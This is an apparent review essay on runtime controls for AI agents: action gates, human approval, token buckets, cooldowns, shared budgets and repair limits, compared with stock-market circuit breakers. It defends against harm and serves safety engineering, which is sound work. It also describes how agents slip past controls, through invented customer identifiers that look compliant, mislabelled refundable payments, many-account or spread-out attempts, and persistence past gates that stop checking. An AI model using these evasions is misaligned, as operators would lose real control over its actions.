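*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with two small open models. In the gated design, the same model planned the next step, proposed the action and then checked it against the policy. A task counted as a safe success only if the final database was correct and the agent had broken no rules.

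The gate stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks were completed safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this outcome the most significant finding about enforcement in the 38 studies it reviewed. After a refusal, the better of the two models completed the task at most 21 per cent of the time, and the recovery rate was close to zero on the harder retail tasks. Checking also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed.

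Most violations in the runs that reached their goal came from invented customer identifiers. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer before changing anything. An agent that makes up an identifier appears to have met this requirement, so its later calls look legitimate. To catch this, the gate would have to check where the identifier came from as well as whether there is one.

Sah and colleagues describe the 94 per cent figure in two ways. Their abstract gives it as a share of unsafe actions, but their introduction gives it as the share of episodes in which the gate intercepted something. The share of episodes is a poor guide to the miss rate, because an episode with one interception and three misses would still count towards it. If the gate refused three proposals in a row within one turn, it also accepted the last one by default so that the episode could continue. Sah and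 colleagues counted any resulting violations as unsafe, but their experiment can't show what a gate that keeps refusing would achieve.

The survey gives this finding its lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single study. Less evidence is needed to show the general point that a gate cannot make the agent find a permitted way to finish. Replacing an action is more promising than blocking it when a suitable replacement exists. Agent-C, the gate mentioned earlier that replaces actions, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

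### When refusing does harm

For some actions, an unnecessary refusal is a minor nuisance. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a gate for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The gate checks, for example, that the installed program accepts the options in a command. The paper treats needless refusals as recoverable, which is reasonable if the agent can rewrite the command.

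A moving machine keeps moving while a gate blocks its actions, so safety engineers use a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, high-performing controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, more thoroughly verified one can take over. A monitor must switch controllers while the simpler one can still bring the machine to safety.

A delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks its position every half second, the robot covers another metre between checks, so the monitor must switch to braking whenever the nearest obstacle is less than 3 metres away. If it allowed the fast controller's next command at 2.5 metres because the command looked harmless, the robot would have only 1.5 metres left at the following check, which is too little to stop.

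Shields apply the same idea to controllers that learn their behaviour. A shield intercepts an action that would break a safety requirement, and many designs then hand over to a backup policy. In those designs, the bound is guaranteed only if someone has shown that the backup works from the states where it takes over.

Some actions become unsafe only after they have begun. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a system that checks a robot's actions beforehand, monitors them and can roll them back. The advance checks stopped about 96 per cent of unauthorised actions, and rival systems with advance checks did equally well. When conditions changed during an action, a robot without monitoring carried on unsafely every time. Monitoring reduced this to 22 per cent of cases, which is still far from a guarantee.

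A gate that refuses actions can also keep a system in a dangerous state. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated power grid that started with some lines overloaded. A language model proposed adjustments, and the gate tried each one on a copy of the simulation before deciding whether to allow it.

A strict gate allows only actions after which no line is overloaded. With this gate, the grid did not recover in any of 21 episodes. This was inevitable because Zhou and colleagues had chosen situations that need several adjustments, and the gate rejects the first. The result is still a useful warning that a seemingly cautious rule, "never allow an action that leads to an unsafe state", prevents recovery from any emergency that takes more than one action to fix.

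A looser gate could allow any action that does not raise the total overload much. With the best version of this gate, the grid recovered in 9 of the 21 episodes. However, the gate can allow a dangerous change because it checks only the total. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an adjustment changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line's overload nearly doubles.

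SiLR instead checks each line and refuses an action that overloads another line or makes an existing overload more than about 5 per cent worse. It allows any other valid action, even if the grid stays overloaded for now. The grid recovered in all 21 episodes with this gate, compared with one in 21 without any gate. The gate helped partly because the agent could make up to three proposals at each step, so it could try again after a refusal.

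On a wider set of 24 situations, SiLR succeeded in all 120 episodes, and a gate based on the total succeeded in 96. The total therefore works much better than it appeared to in the first comparison, but still not well enough for a grid.

SiLR's bound applies its 5 per cent tolerance at every step, so an overload could grow by about 48 per cent (1.05^8 ≈ 1.48) over the eight steps of an episode without a single refusal. The bound also requires the simulation to predict exactly what the real system will do, which it did in the experiment because the "real" grid was the same simulation.

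Software can also get stuck between two safe states. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database table. It creates the table, copies the records, switches the website to the new table, and deletes the old one. A gate that blocks the agent during the copying does no harm, because the website still uses the old table.

If the agent switches the website to the new table after copying only 600,000 records, the other 400,000 customers are missing from the website. Blocking all further actions would leave it broken. Switching back is better, but orders placed since the switch exist only in the new table, and somebody has to copy them to the old one. If the agent has also deleted the old table, switching back is impossible, and the only safe course is to complete the new table from a backup.

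The safe default therefore changes from one step to the next, and a gate that judges each command separately cannot determine which default applies, so the operator has to work this out before the first command. A well-designed gate would block the migration until there is a tested way to reverse it, and block the deletion until someone has compared the two tables. It helps if the database can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. PostgreSQL can include most changes to a table's structure in a transaction, whereas MySQL generally commits them immediately.

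### Asking a person

A gate can hold an action until a person approves it, instead of refusing it. For the purposes of a bound, that person is a second detector. They can approve acceptable actions that the gate would have blocked, but they can also approve violations that the gate had caught.

Suppose the invented email detector from earlier is set to a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-block rate of 20 per cent, and a person reviews everything it flags. The person approves nine in ten of the acceptable emails and, by mistake, one in five of the violating ones. The false-block rate falls from 20 to 2 per cent, but the miss rate rises from 5 to 24 per cent, because the person releases a fifth of the 95 per cent of violating emails that the detector caught. If the person approves everything, the miss rate is 100 per cent and the gate only delays the harm.

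How often people approve requests without checking them is therefore crucial, but the experiments with gates did not measure it. The customers in τ-bench and τ²-bench are language models, and Ray's gates blocked calls without consulting anyone. An operator cannot work it out from an approval log either, because a person who approves 95 per cent of requests may be careless or may be seeing requests that mostly deserve approval. A better test is to insert known violations, with their effects disabled, into the stream of requests and count how many the person approves.

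The number of approval requests probably matters a great deal. Reddy and colleagues' rules refused 132 calls in 250 runs, about one every two runs, and a person could plausibly examine each one. If Ray's strict gate had asked for approval instead of blocking, a person would have had to judge 78 per cent of the agent's calls, which is close to doing the agent's job. The quality of the requests matters too, because a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms could get used to approving calls without checking them. Of the baggage rule's 42 alarms, 40 were wrong.

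The protection a gate gives also depends on who approves the action. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to summarise an irreversible transaction and obtain the customer's explicit consent. This protects customers from an agent that misunderstood them, but it does not protect the airline from the customer who lied about her booking date, because she would confirm the cancellation.

Human approval must apply to the exact action that the system will carry out. If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, or if the agent can change the amount of a transfer after approval, the reviewer has approved something other than the transfer that takes place. The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. Refusing after ten minutes suits an email but may not suit an insulin decision at two in the morning, when a person is least likely to reply.

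### The conditions under which gates fail

Many failures happen because the relevant check never runs on the harmful action. The gate in *Think Before You Act* checks only two kinds of action, changes to records and attempts to hand the customer over to a human, and lets everything else through. This is sensible when reading is harmless, but it is not enough to enforce the assistant's privacy rule if a "read-only" search sends the query text to an outside company.

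Even when a check exists, its questions may not cover the error. The researchers labelled 260 proposed changes and found 101 incorrect, but 42 of those broke none of the conditions that the gate's questions covered. The questions came from the airline's policy. These 42 calls complied with the policy but did something other than what the customer had asked for, so even a judge that answered every question correctly would have passed them.

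Some gates stop checking after a number of refusals. The gate in *Think Before You Act* commits an agent's next proposal without checking it once the agent has used its two revisions, and Sah and colleagues' gate does much the same after three attempts. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the gates no longer bound outcomes when the agent persists. Stopping the agent completely would also prevent endless loops, without letting the action through.

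A gate can also fail because it does not interpret the code that an action runs. If the agent proposes to run a script called "monthly report", the gate can confirm that the command is well formed and that the script exists, but this doesn't show whether the script also sends email. It helps to check at a lower level, for example by intercepting a program's requests to the operating system, or to require programs to declare their effects as structured data. Where neither is possible, the bound holds only if the gate refuses code it cannot interpret.

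Finally, harm can build up over steps that the gate correctly permits one by one, like the small increases in load that SiLR allows. A budget can prevent this if it limits the right quantity and counts contributions from every agent and every route.

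## Rate limits, budgets and cooldowns in calculation and simulation

Rate limits, budgets and cooldowns track past actions, so they can stop harm that builds up from individually acceptable actions. Most of their bounds follow from simple arithmetic, and simulations are useful mainly for showing what happens when an assumption behind the arithmetic fails.

### Token buckets

The simplest rate limit counts the actions in each clock hour and resets to zero on the hour. With a ceiling of 20 emails an hour, the assistant can send 20 at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00, so a 60-minute period can contain 40 emails.

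A token bucket avoids this. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and the gate refuses any action for which no token is left. At the start of a period of length T, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and during the period it gains at most rT more. Every action needs a token, so the number of actions in the period is at most

b + rT.

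An agent can reach this number, apart from rounding, by starting with a full bucket and spending each new token as it arrives. If b is 5 and r is 20, the assistant can send at most 25 emails in any hour and 485 in any day. The capacity matters most over short periods. In any ten minutes, the assistant can send at most 8 emails, 5 of them using saved tokens.

If no single action can lose more than L dollars, the loss over the period is at most (b + rT) × L. Suppose the same bucket governs transfers of at most 40 dollars each. The assistant can then lose at most 1,000 dollars in an hour. If the operator is certain to notice a fault and close the account within half an hour, the assistant can make at most 15 transfers in one incident and lose at most 600 dollars. If nobody intervenes, the possible loss grows by 19,200 dollars a day.

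The bound is only as good as L. A single email can carry an entire customer database as an attachment, so a limit of 25 emails an hour does little to restrict how much personal data leaves the company. The operator should instead count something that tracks the harm more closely, such as the number of customer records the assistant reads.

### Cooldowns that expire

Suppose the gate closes the email tool for an hour after every third attempt it blocks. An attacker controls the agent and makes it repeatedly try to send a forbidden email. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the detector.

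If we ignore the rare successes, one of any three consecutive attempts starts a cooldown. The fourth attempt therefore comes at least an hour after the first, and the seventh at least two hours after the first. In general, if a cooldown of length C follows every k blocked attempts, a period of length T contains at most k + kT/C attempts. This is the token-bucket bound with a capacity of k and a refill rate of k/C. In the example, it allows about 72 attempts a day, or 75 if the day both begins and ends with a burst.

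If each of 72 attempts in a day has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^72, or about 52 per cent. Over a week at the same rate, it is over 99 per cent. Without the assumption of independence, the chance for one day can be anywhere between 1 and 72 per cent.

The cooldown still gives the operator a lot more time. An agent that tries once a second reaches an even chance of success in just over a minute without a cooldown, but needs about 22 hours with it. If somebody always reviews the first cooldown within two hours and shuts the agent down, the agent gets at most nine attempts and has about a 9 per cent chance of success.

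A cooldown that always expires therefore limits how often the agent can try, but not its total number of attempts. If the cooldown starts at one hour and doubles each time, the agent gets 42 attempts in a year instead of about 26,000, but it still has a 34 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the total keeps growing. Limiting the total requires a full stop that only a person can lift. If the tenth trigger stops the agent for good, it gets 30 attempts and a 26 per cent chance. Anthropic's auto mode has such a limit, at twenty denials, but it applies only to a single session.

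These figures assume that the detector catches nearly every attempt, because an attempt it misses does not count towards the trigger. If the detector misses half the attempts, the agent makes six on average by the third block, and three succeed. With a one-hour cooldown, about 72 forbidden emails get through a day. A token bucket counts every email, so its bound does not depend on the detector.

### A cooldown joined to a detector

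An operator can combine a cooldown with a detector for unwanted behavior. *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II* (Chua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this for a replication of AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. The controller sits between the program and the game, and releases a proposed action only if the cooldown has ended and the detector does not flag the action. Otherwise it sends a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. The detector looks for patterns of play that the researchers class as toxic, such as harassing the opponent's workers.

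This cooldown limits the rate of all the program's actions, whether or not anything looks wrong, so it works like a token bucket that holds one token. A quarter-second pause after each action would allow at most 241 actions in any minute, even if the detector makes errors.

Starting the pause after refused actions too can reduce how often forbidden actions get through. Suppose the program proposes ten forbidden actions a second and the detector misses 5 per cent of them. If refusals do not start the pause, a forbidden action gets through about every two seconds. If they do, the controller considers only four proposals a second, and one gets through about every five seconds. The published rule, which updates the cooldown after every step, permits either choice.

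The no-op is the safe default here, but doing nothing during an attack can lose the game. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that replacing actions changes how the rest of the game goes, and that the program may keep proposing an action the controller blocks. The controller can therefore make the program play worse even though it leaves the trained program unaltered.

The researchers tested the system with human players and kept 32 responses, 23 of them from people who faced the same controlled opponent. They told 13 of these people that the opponent was highly capable and withheld this from the other 10. On scales from 1 to 5, the informed players rated the opponent as less fair (2.62 against 3.90) and more toxic (2.85 against 2.00), but trusted it more (4.31 against 3.50). The groups were small, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion. The ratings also provide little evidence about the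 control itself, because they measure perceptions and the study does not establish how often the controller intervened.

### What a gate remembers

A gate without memory always treats the same request the same way. If it allows one small transfer, it will also allow the five-hundredth identical one, so it can limit the total only by blocking the first one too.

Fernandez (2026) demonstrates this in *Agent Control Protocol* with a gate that gives each request a risk score. The gate approves requests that score up to 39, refers those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score higher. One agent made 500 requests for financial transfers, each with a base score of 35. Fernandez ran them through the gate twice, once with the gate's record of earlier requests intact and once with every count in that record set to zero.

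| Outcome | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 2 |
| Referred to a person | 0 | 8 |
| Denied on score | 0 | 3 |
| Refused during cooldown | 0 | 487 |

When the gate has memory, it adds 15 points from the third request onwards because the agent keeps making the same kind of request. This brings the score to 50, which sends the request to a person. From the eleventh request, the gate adds another 20 points because the agent has made more than ten requests in a minute, and the score reaches 70. The third denial starts a cooldown, which blocks all the requests that follow.

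Fernandez gave all 500 requests the same timestamp, so the cooldown could not expire. In a real run, time would pass and the agent could try again later. The comparison shows that the scoring rules behave as designed and that a gate cannot apply them without a record of the past. It does not measure how well the gate separates harmful requests from acceptable ones, because every request was individually valid. A payroll agent paying 500 salaries might look much the same, and the gate would approve only two of the payments.

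Fernandez also used a model checker, a program that explores the states a simplified model of a system can reach and looks for violations of stated properties. These properties include the gate enforcing an active cooldown and the cooldown eventually expiring. With one agent, the checker generated about 5.7 million states and found no violation. With two agents, it explored about 4.3 billion distinct states and found no violation of the safety properties, but it ran out of disk space before finishing. The model covers a limited time and simplifies the scoring, and Fernandez avoids calling the protocol "formally verified". Even if both properties hold in the real system, a cooldown that always expires leaves the total unbounded.

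Memory can also cause false blocks. An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's requests together. In one test, an agent read harmless public data 11 times and then requested a sensitive transfer. The transfer would normally have scored 50 and been referred to a person, but the earlier reads raised its score to 70 and the gate denied it. Fernandez changed the rule to count requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. The transfer then scored 50 again, and the gate still denied the eleventh request of the same kind.

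Fernandez acknowledges that under the narrower count, an agent can spread its activity over many combinations and stay below the rate threshold in each. A wider count lets less activity through but also obstructs unrelated work. All these results come from Fernandez's own tests of the protocol.

Multiple accounts create the same problem on a larger scale. If each account has its own cooldown, ten accounts can make ten times as many attempts as one. In the earlier example, that means 720 attempts a day and a chance of success above 99.9 per cent. A per-account limit therefore bounds the total rate only if something also limits the number of accounts. Otherwise the operator has to attach the limit to something the accounts share, such as the bank account used for payment or the database they read.

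A cooldown held in shared state can let one customer disrupt service for another. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying cooldowns for rate-limit errors only to the customer who triggered the errors, and keeping shared cooldowns for real faults in the service.

### Fifty agents and one tolerance

Money is easier to pool across agents than suspicion, because their charges add up. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent has its own rate limit and may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, while the company is willing to risk a total of 250,000 dollars over a trading day. The danger is that an alert about rising prices prompts all the agents to buy at once.

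The simulation divides the day into 1,000 steps. In a calm step each agent proposes a purchase with probability 0.0005, and during a burst of 50 steps the probability rises to 0.05. Together the agents make, on average, about 24 proposals in the calm periods and 125 in the burst. The median purchase is about 15,000 dollars. The company can usually recover part of the money by cancelling or reselling, and the simulation draws the recovered share at random, with a mean of 75 per cent. The company's exposure is the part it cannot recover.

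Before a purchase commits, the shared budget charges it 52 per cent of its price. This percentage was chosen so that the real loss exceeds the charge only 5 per cent of the time. The gate refuses any purchase whose charge would take the total above 250,000 dollars.

A purchase of exactly 15,000 dollars carries a charge of 7,800 dollars, so the budget allows 32 such purchases. Each loses only 3,750 dollars on average, so together they lose about 120,000 dollars, or 0.48 of the tolerance. The simulation produced the same ratio.

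| Control | Average exposure as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Individual limits, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Individual limits, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Circuit breaker, no delay | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, 50-step delay | 2.2 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

The 50 agents together exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs when they had only individual limits, although no agent broke its own limit. They stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs with the shared budget, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.3 per cent.

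The figure of 48 overstates the problem because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at 250,000 dollars while increasing the number of agents twentyfold, which multiplied 2.4 by 20. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss. Still, the calculation shows that individual limits have to shrink as a fleet grows, whereas the figure for a shared budget stayed near 0.48 at every size.

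The circuit breaker stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, much as an exchange halts trading after a large fall in prices. Even with instant observation, it stops them slightly too late because the loss that trips it has already happened. An operator could correct for this by lowering the threshold, but a delay in observing losses is harder to correct. A delay of 50 steps is as long as the burst, so most of the purchases have gone through by the time the breaker trips.

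Dividing the budget equally among the agents would give the same bound without a shared record. But each agent would then have only 5,000 dollars of charges to spend, which is not enough for a purchase above about 9,600 dollars, and a typical purchase is larger than that.

A shared record must handle purchases that arrive at the same time. If two servers both read a remaining balance of 10,000 dollars and each approves a charge of 8,000, the fleet overspends by 6,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design therefore reserves the charge in a single step that no other purchase can interrupt, confirms it when the purchase commits, and releases it if the agent cancels. The gate checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company together. In their tests, the accounting took a few millionths of a second on one machine, but a budget spread over several machines would take longer because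 the machines would have to coordinate.

An agent's budget also needs to cover work it hands to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that a sub-agent can never have a higher ceiling than its parent and that it inherits the amount its parent has already spent. If the parent has a budget of 100 and has spent 60, the sub-agent can spend at most 40. Two sub-agents working at once also need to draw on one balance, since otherwise each could spend 40 and bring the total to 140.

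The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence of this in published runs of τ-bench and AgentDojo. When AgentDojo agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, on average 84 per cent of them responded with the same external action. These agents ran separately in a benchmark rather than as a company's fleet, but the result suggests that agents often react alike to the same text.

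### Declared charges and real losses

The budget comes with two guarantees of very different strength. The first is that the total of declared charges never exceeds the budget, whatever the agents propose. It holds provided the system correctly identifies the acting agent, keeps one consistent balance, counts each confirmation only once and takes its charges from a trusted source. The second is that real losses stay within the company's tolerance, which also requires the charges to be correct.

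Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several kinds of error in the charges. When every charge was half the correct amount, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs, as one would expect, because halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget. When the charges were four times too high, the fleet could carry out only 5 per cent of the purchases by value. An operator will soon notice that purchases are failing, but charges that are too low produce no error message.

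An agent might also gain by describing a non-refundable payment as refundable, since refundable payments carry a lower charge. In the simulation, this led to overspending in 77 per cent of runs. The researchers propose that trusted software classify each action from the tool and the request, and charge anything it cannot identify at the highest matching rate.

The most worrying failure can happen without any false description. The charges assume that the company recovers 75 per cent of its money on average, but the event that makes everyone buy may also make it difficult to cancel or resell. When the researchers lowered average recovery during the burst to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, while the ledger showed the fleet within its budget. For the 32 purchases of 15,000 dollars each, the average loss would rise from 120,000 to 360,000 dollars.

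Raising the charges after a burst has begun helps only if the system detects the burst almost immediately. When detection took five steps, the fleet still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of runs. When it took ten, the results were no better than if the system had never detected the burst.

Charging the full price of every purchase against the budget is safer. In this simulation, a purchase cannot lose more than its price, so the second guarantee would follow from the first. But the budget would admit only 16 purchases of 15,000 dollars instead of 32. In a test that mixed refundable and final payments, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that charges based on payment type let the agents carry out 1.8 times as much business as a cap on full prices. Whether that gain is worth the weaker guarantee depends on how well the operator knows the recovery rates, which may be unknown during a crisis.

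### The work a budget refuses

In the main simulation, the budget admitted all routine purchases before the burst but only 14 per cent of those in the burst. Some of the refused purchases may have been good, since buying before a price rise is sensible. The budget measures only exposure, so it cannot separate good purchases from bad ones.

Once the burst had used up the budget, ordinary purchases also failed until the next budget period. Doubling the budget left more room for ordinary purchases, but the fleet then exceeded the company's tolerance in up to 33 per cent of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also let a person approve up to 50 further purchases per period, which restored 93 per cent of the business after the burst and added 75,000 dollars of exposure. The simulation does not count approved exposure as overspending, so a careless approver could exceed the tolerance without raising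 the failure rate.

When agents share a budget, one faulty agent can also stop the others by using it up first. In a test with one rogue workflow, a normal workflow completed only 48 per cent of its work. Capping each workflow at 60 per cent of the total budget raised this to 89 per cent.

Budgets that reset have the same weakness as cooldowns that expire. When an attacker spread a campaign over three budget periods, the resets let 72 per cent of it through. No period exceeded its limit, but the total kept growing. A ceiling of 1.5 times the tolerance over the whole campaign either shut the fleet down or made no difference. Bounding the total still requires a long-term ceiling, but the operator has to set it for the amount of legitimate business expected over that time.

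A refusal can be less disruptive if it produces something useful. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a gate that charges risky actions against a reserve before they run. If an action does not fit within the reserve, the gate replaces it with a fixed default for that kind of action. A deletion becomes a log entry describing it, and a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve. In a test with a live database, a small reserve prevented losses from all three language models, but the models differed in how many new proposals they made after a refusal.

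Chen's gate runs some actions, including small payments, without deducting anything from the reserve. Under that rule alone, a thousand small refunds would not reduce the reserve, so they would need a separate cap.

### Spending limits known before a run

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to calculate, before a multi-step task starts, the most it can cost. In each step, an agent attempts the work, and a separate checker that the agent cannot alter accepts or rejects the result. Each step has a maximum number of attempts.

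If each step has a maximum number of attempts and the system never repeats a finished step, the worst-case total is the sum of those maximums. For example, a task that allows 3 attempts at research, 3 at drafting and 4 at final review takes at most 10 attempts.

The calculation is harder if a failure in the review can send the work back to the research step. That step and everything after it then get their full number of attempts again. If the operator allows at most R such repairs in the whole run, the number of attempts is at most

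(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ),

where mᵢ is the maximum for step i. With two repairs, the example needs at most 30 attempts. If no attempt can cost more than 2 dollars, the agents' work on the task costs at most 60 dollars, and the operator can read this off the configuration before the run begins.

The limit on repairs has to cover the whole run. If each step had its own repair allowance and a repair restored that allowance, two steps could send work back to each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore does not start a task that permits repairs but sets no overall limit on them.

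The repair count also has to survive a crash. The software calculates it from a permanent log, because a count held only in memory would return to zero after every restart. When the researchers removed this safeguard in a test, the run never ended. The assistant's daily cap and any cooldown must also survive a restart to be of much use.

A time limit must also specify what it includes. If a task has 60 minutes and the operator wants a written summary when time runs out, the software reserves part of the 60 minutes for writing it. The limit excludes the checker's time, because stopping a check halfway would produce no verdict. The task can therefore run past 60 minutes by as long as the checker takes, and if the checker never finishes, the task's total time has no bound.

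All these limits cap effort, but a single attempt costing a few cents can still delete a database. More attempts also make it more likely that a fallible checker will accept bad work.

A written limit may also have no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where a declared bound was not enforced, including one in the assumptions of their proofs. An operator can look for such cases by setting each ceiling very low in a test and confirming that the run stops there.

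## The record of automatic trading halts

US stock exchanges have had automatic trading pauses since 1988, and software now does much of the trading they interrupt. The record of these pauses shows how cooldowns work when real money is at stake and traders know the rules.

Some researchers want to copy these pauses for AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which agents buy services from one another and circuit breakers slow or halt trading when warning signs pass a threshold. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, as a case study for AI agents.

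### Halts, price bands and checks on orders

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls too far below its previous close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for investors by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the current thresholds. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time ends the trading day.

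Exchanges set a price band around each individual stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is 100 dollars and the band is 5 per cent, no trade can take place below 95 or above 105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The width of the band depends on the stock and its price.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies before an order reaches an exchange. Brokers with direct access to the market must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch orders that look mistaken in price or size, or that look like accidental duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

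In the terms used for AI agents, this rule requires an action gate with a budget. It is the only one of the three controls that can cap a firm's exposure. A market-wide halt begins only after the fall that triggers it, and it does not limit how far prices drop once trading resumes. A price band blocks individual trades, but it moves with the average price, so a stock can fall by 5 per cent, pause, and then fall again within a lower band.

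The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, describes several attempts to find a suitable threshold for the market-wide halt. In January 1997 the exchanges set the first trigger at a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 5.4 per cent. By October the index had risen, so 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent. The trigger halted trading on 27 October, and after the market reopened, a second trigger closed it for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low, since the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10 per cent. The Dow later fell about 9 per cent in 13 minutes during the Flash Crash, which was not enough to trigger a halt.

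### Knight Capital, August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that the broker Knight Capital had controls on several of its systems, but not adequate ones on the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old part of its code had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using this code in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in 2005, and never retested the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old code. When orders with this flag arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending small orders, because the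 counter that would have stopped it was no longer there.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and it lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and had no connection to the system that sent orders. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old code to run there too.

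On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second. A gate that enforced the account's own limit would have started refusing orders within about a second, and even a ceiling of 200 million dollars would have stopped them in about 80 seconds. People eventually stopped the program, but nothing had capped the loss in advance.

A rule already required such a gate. Knight had reviewed its controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but the reviews did not cover a malfunction in the order program itself. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

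### The United States, March 2020

The market-wide breaker fired four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, each time at the 7 per cent threshold. The MWCB Working Group gives these times and falls in the S&P 500, measured from the previous close:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
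| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. A data processor received a new index value every second and compared it with the threshold. When the index reached the threshold, the processor sent out the halt, and trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities. The Chicago futures exchange CME did not receive that data feed. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days.

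On all four days the index fell below the 7 per cent line again after the halt, so the halts did not cap the loss. The Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, and bases this mainly on the drop in volatility after trading resumed. This evidence is weak because volatility might have fallen anyway, and the group could not compare the same days without halts. The group's members were also judging a system that their own exchanges run.

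*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a better design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. Trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and on balance the study supports the halts. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts.

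### China, January 2016

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) recount in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule, hitting the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, when the trading session lasted half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

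*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. Many observers suspected that the circuit breaker had helped cause the price falls that triggered it.

### The magnet effect

Suppose an index is down 6 per cent and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7 per cent. Anyone who needs to sell today has a reason to sell now, and this selling may trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

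In the model of Chen and colleagues, the effect arises without any panic. Two groups of investors trade a share that pays one uncertain dividend at the end of the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. Without a breaker, the price is an average of what the share is worth to each group, weighted by the groups' wealth. If the optimists have 90 per cent of the wealth and value the share at 100 dollars, and the pessimists value it at 90, the price is 99. (These figures are invented, and they hold the valuations fixed, which the model does not.)

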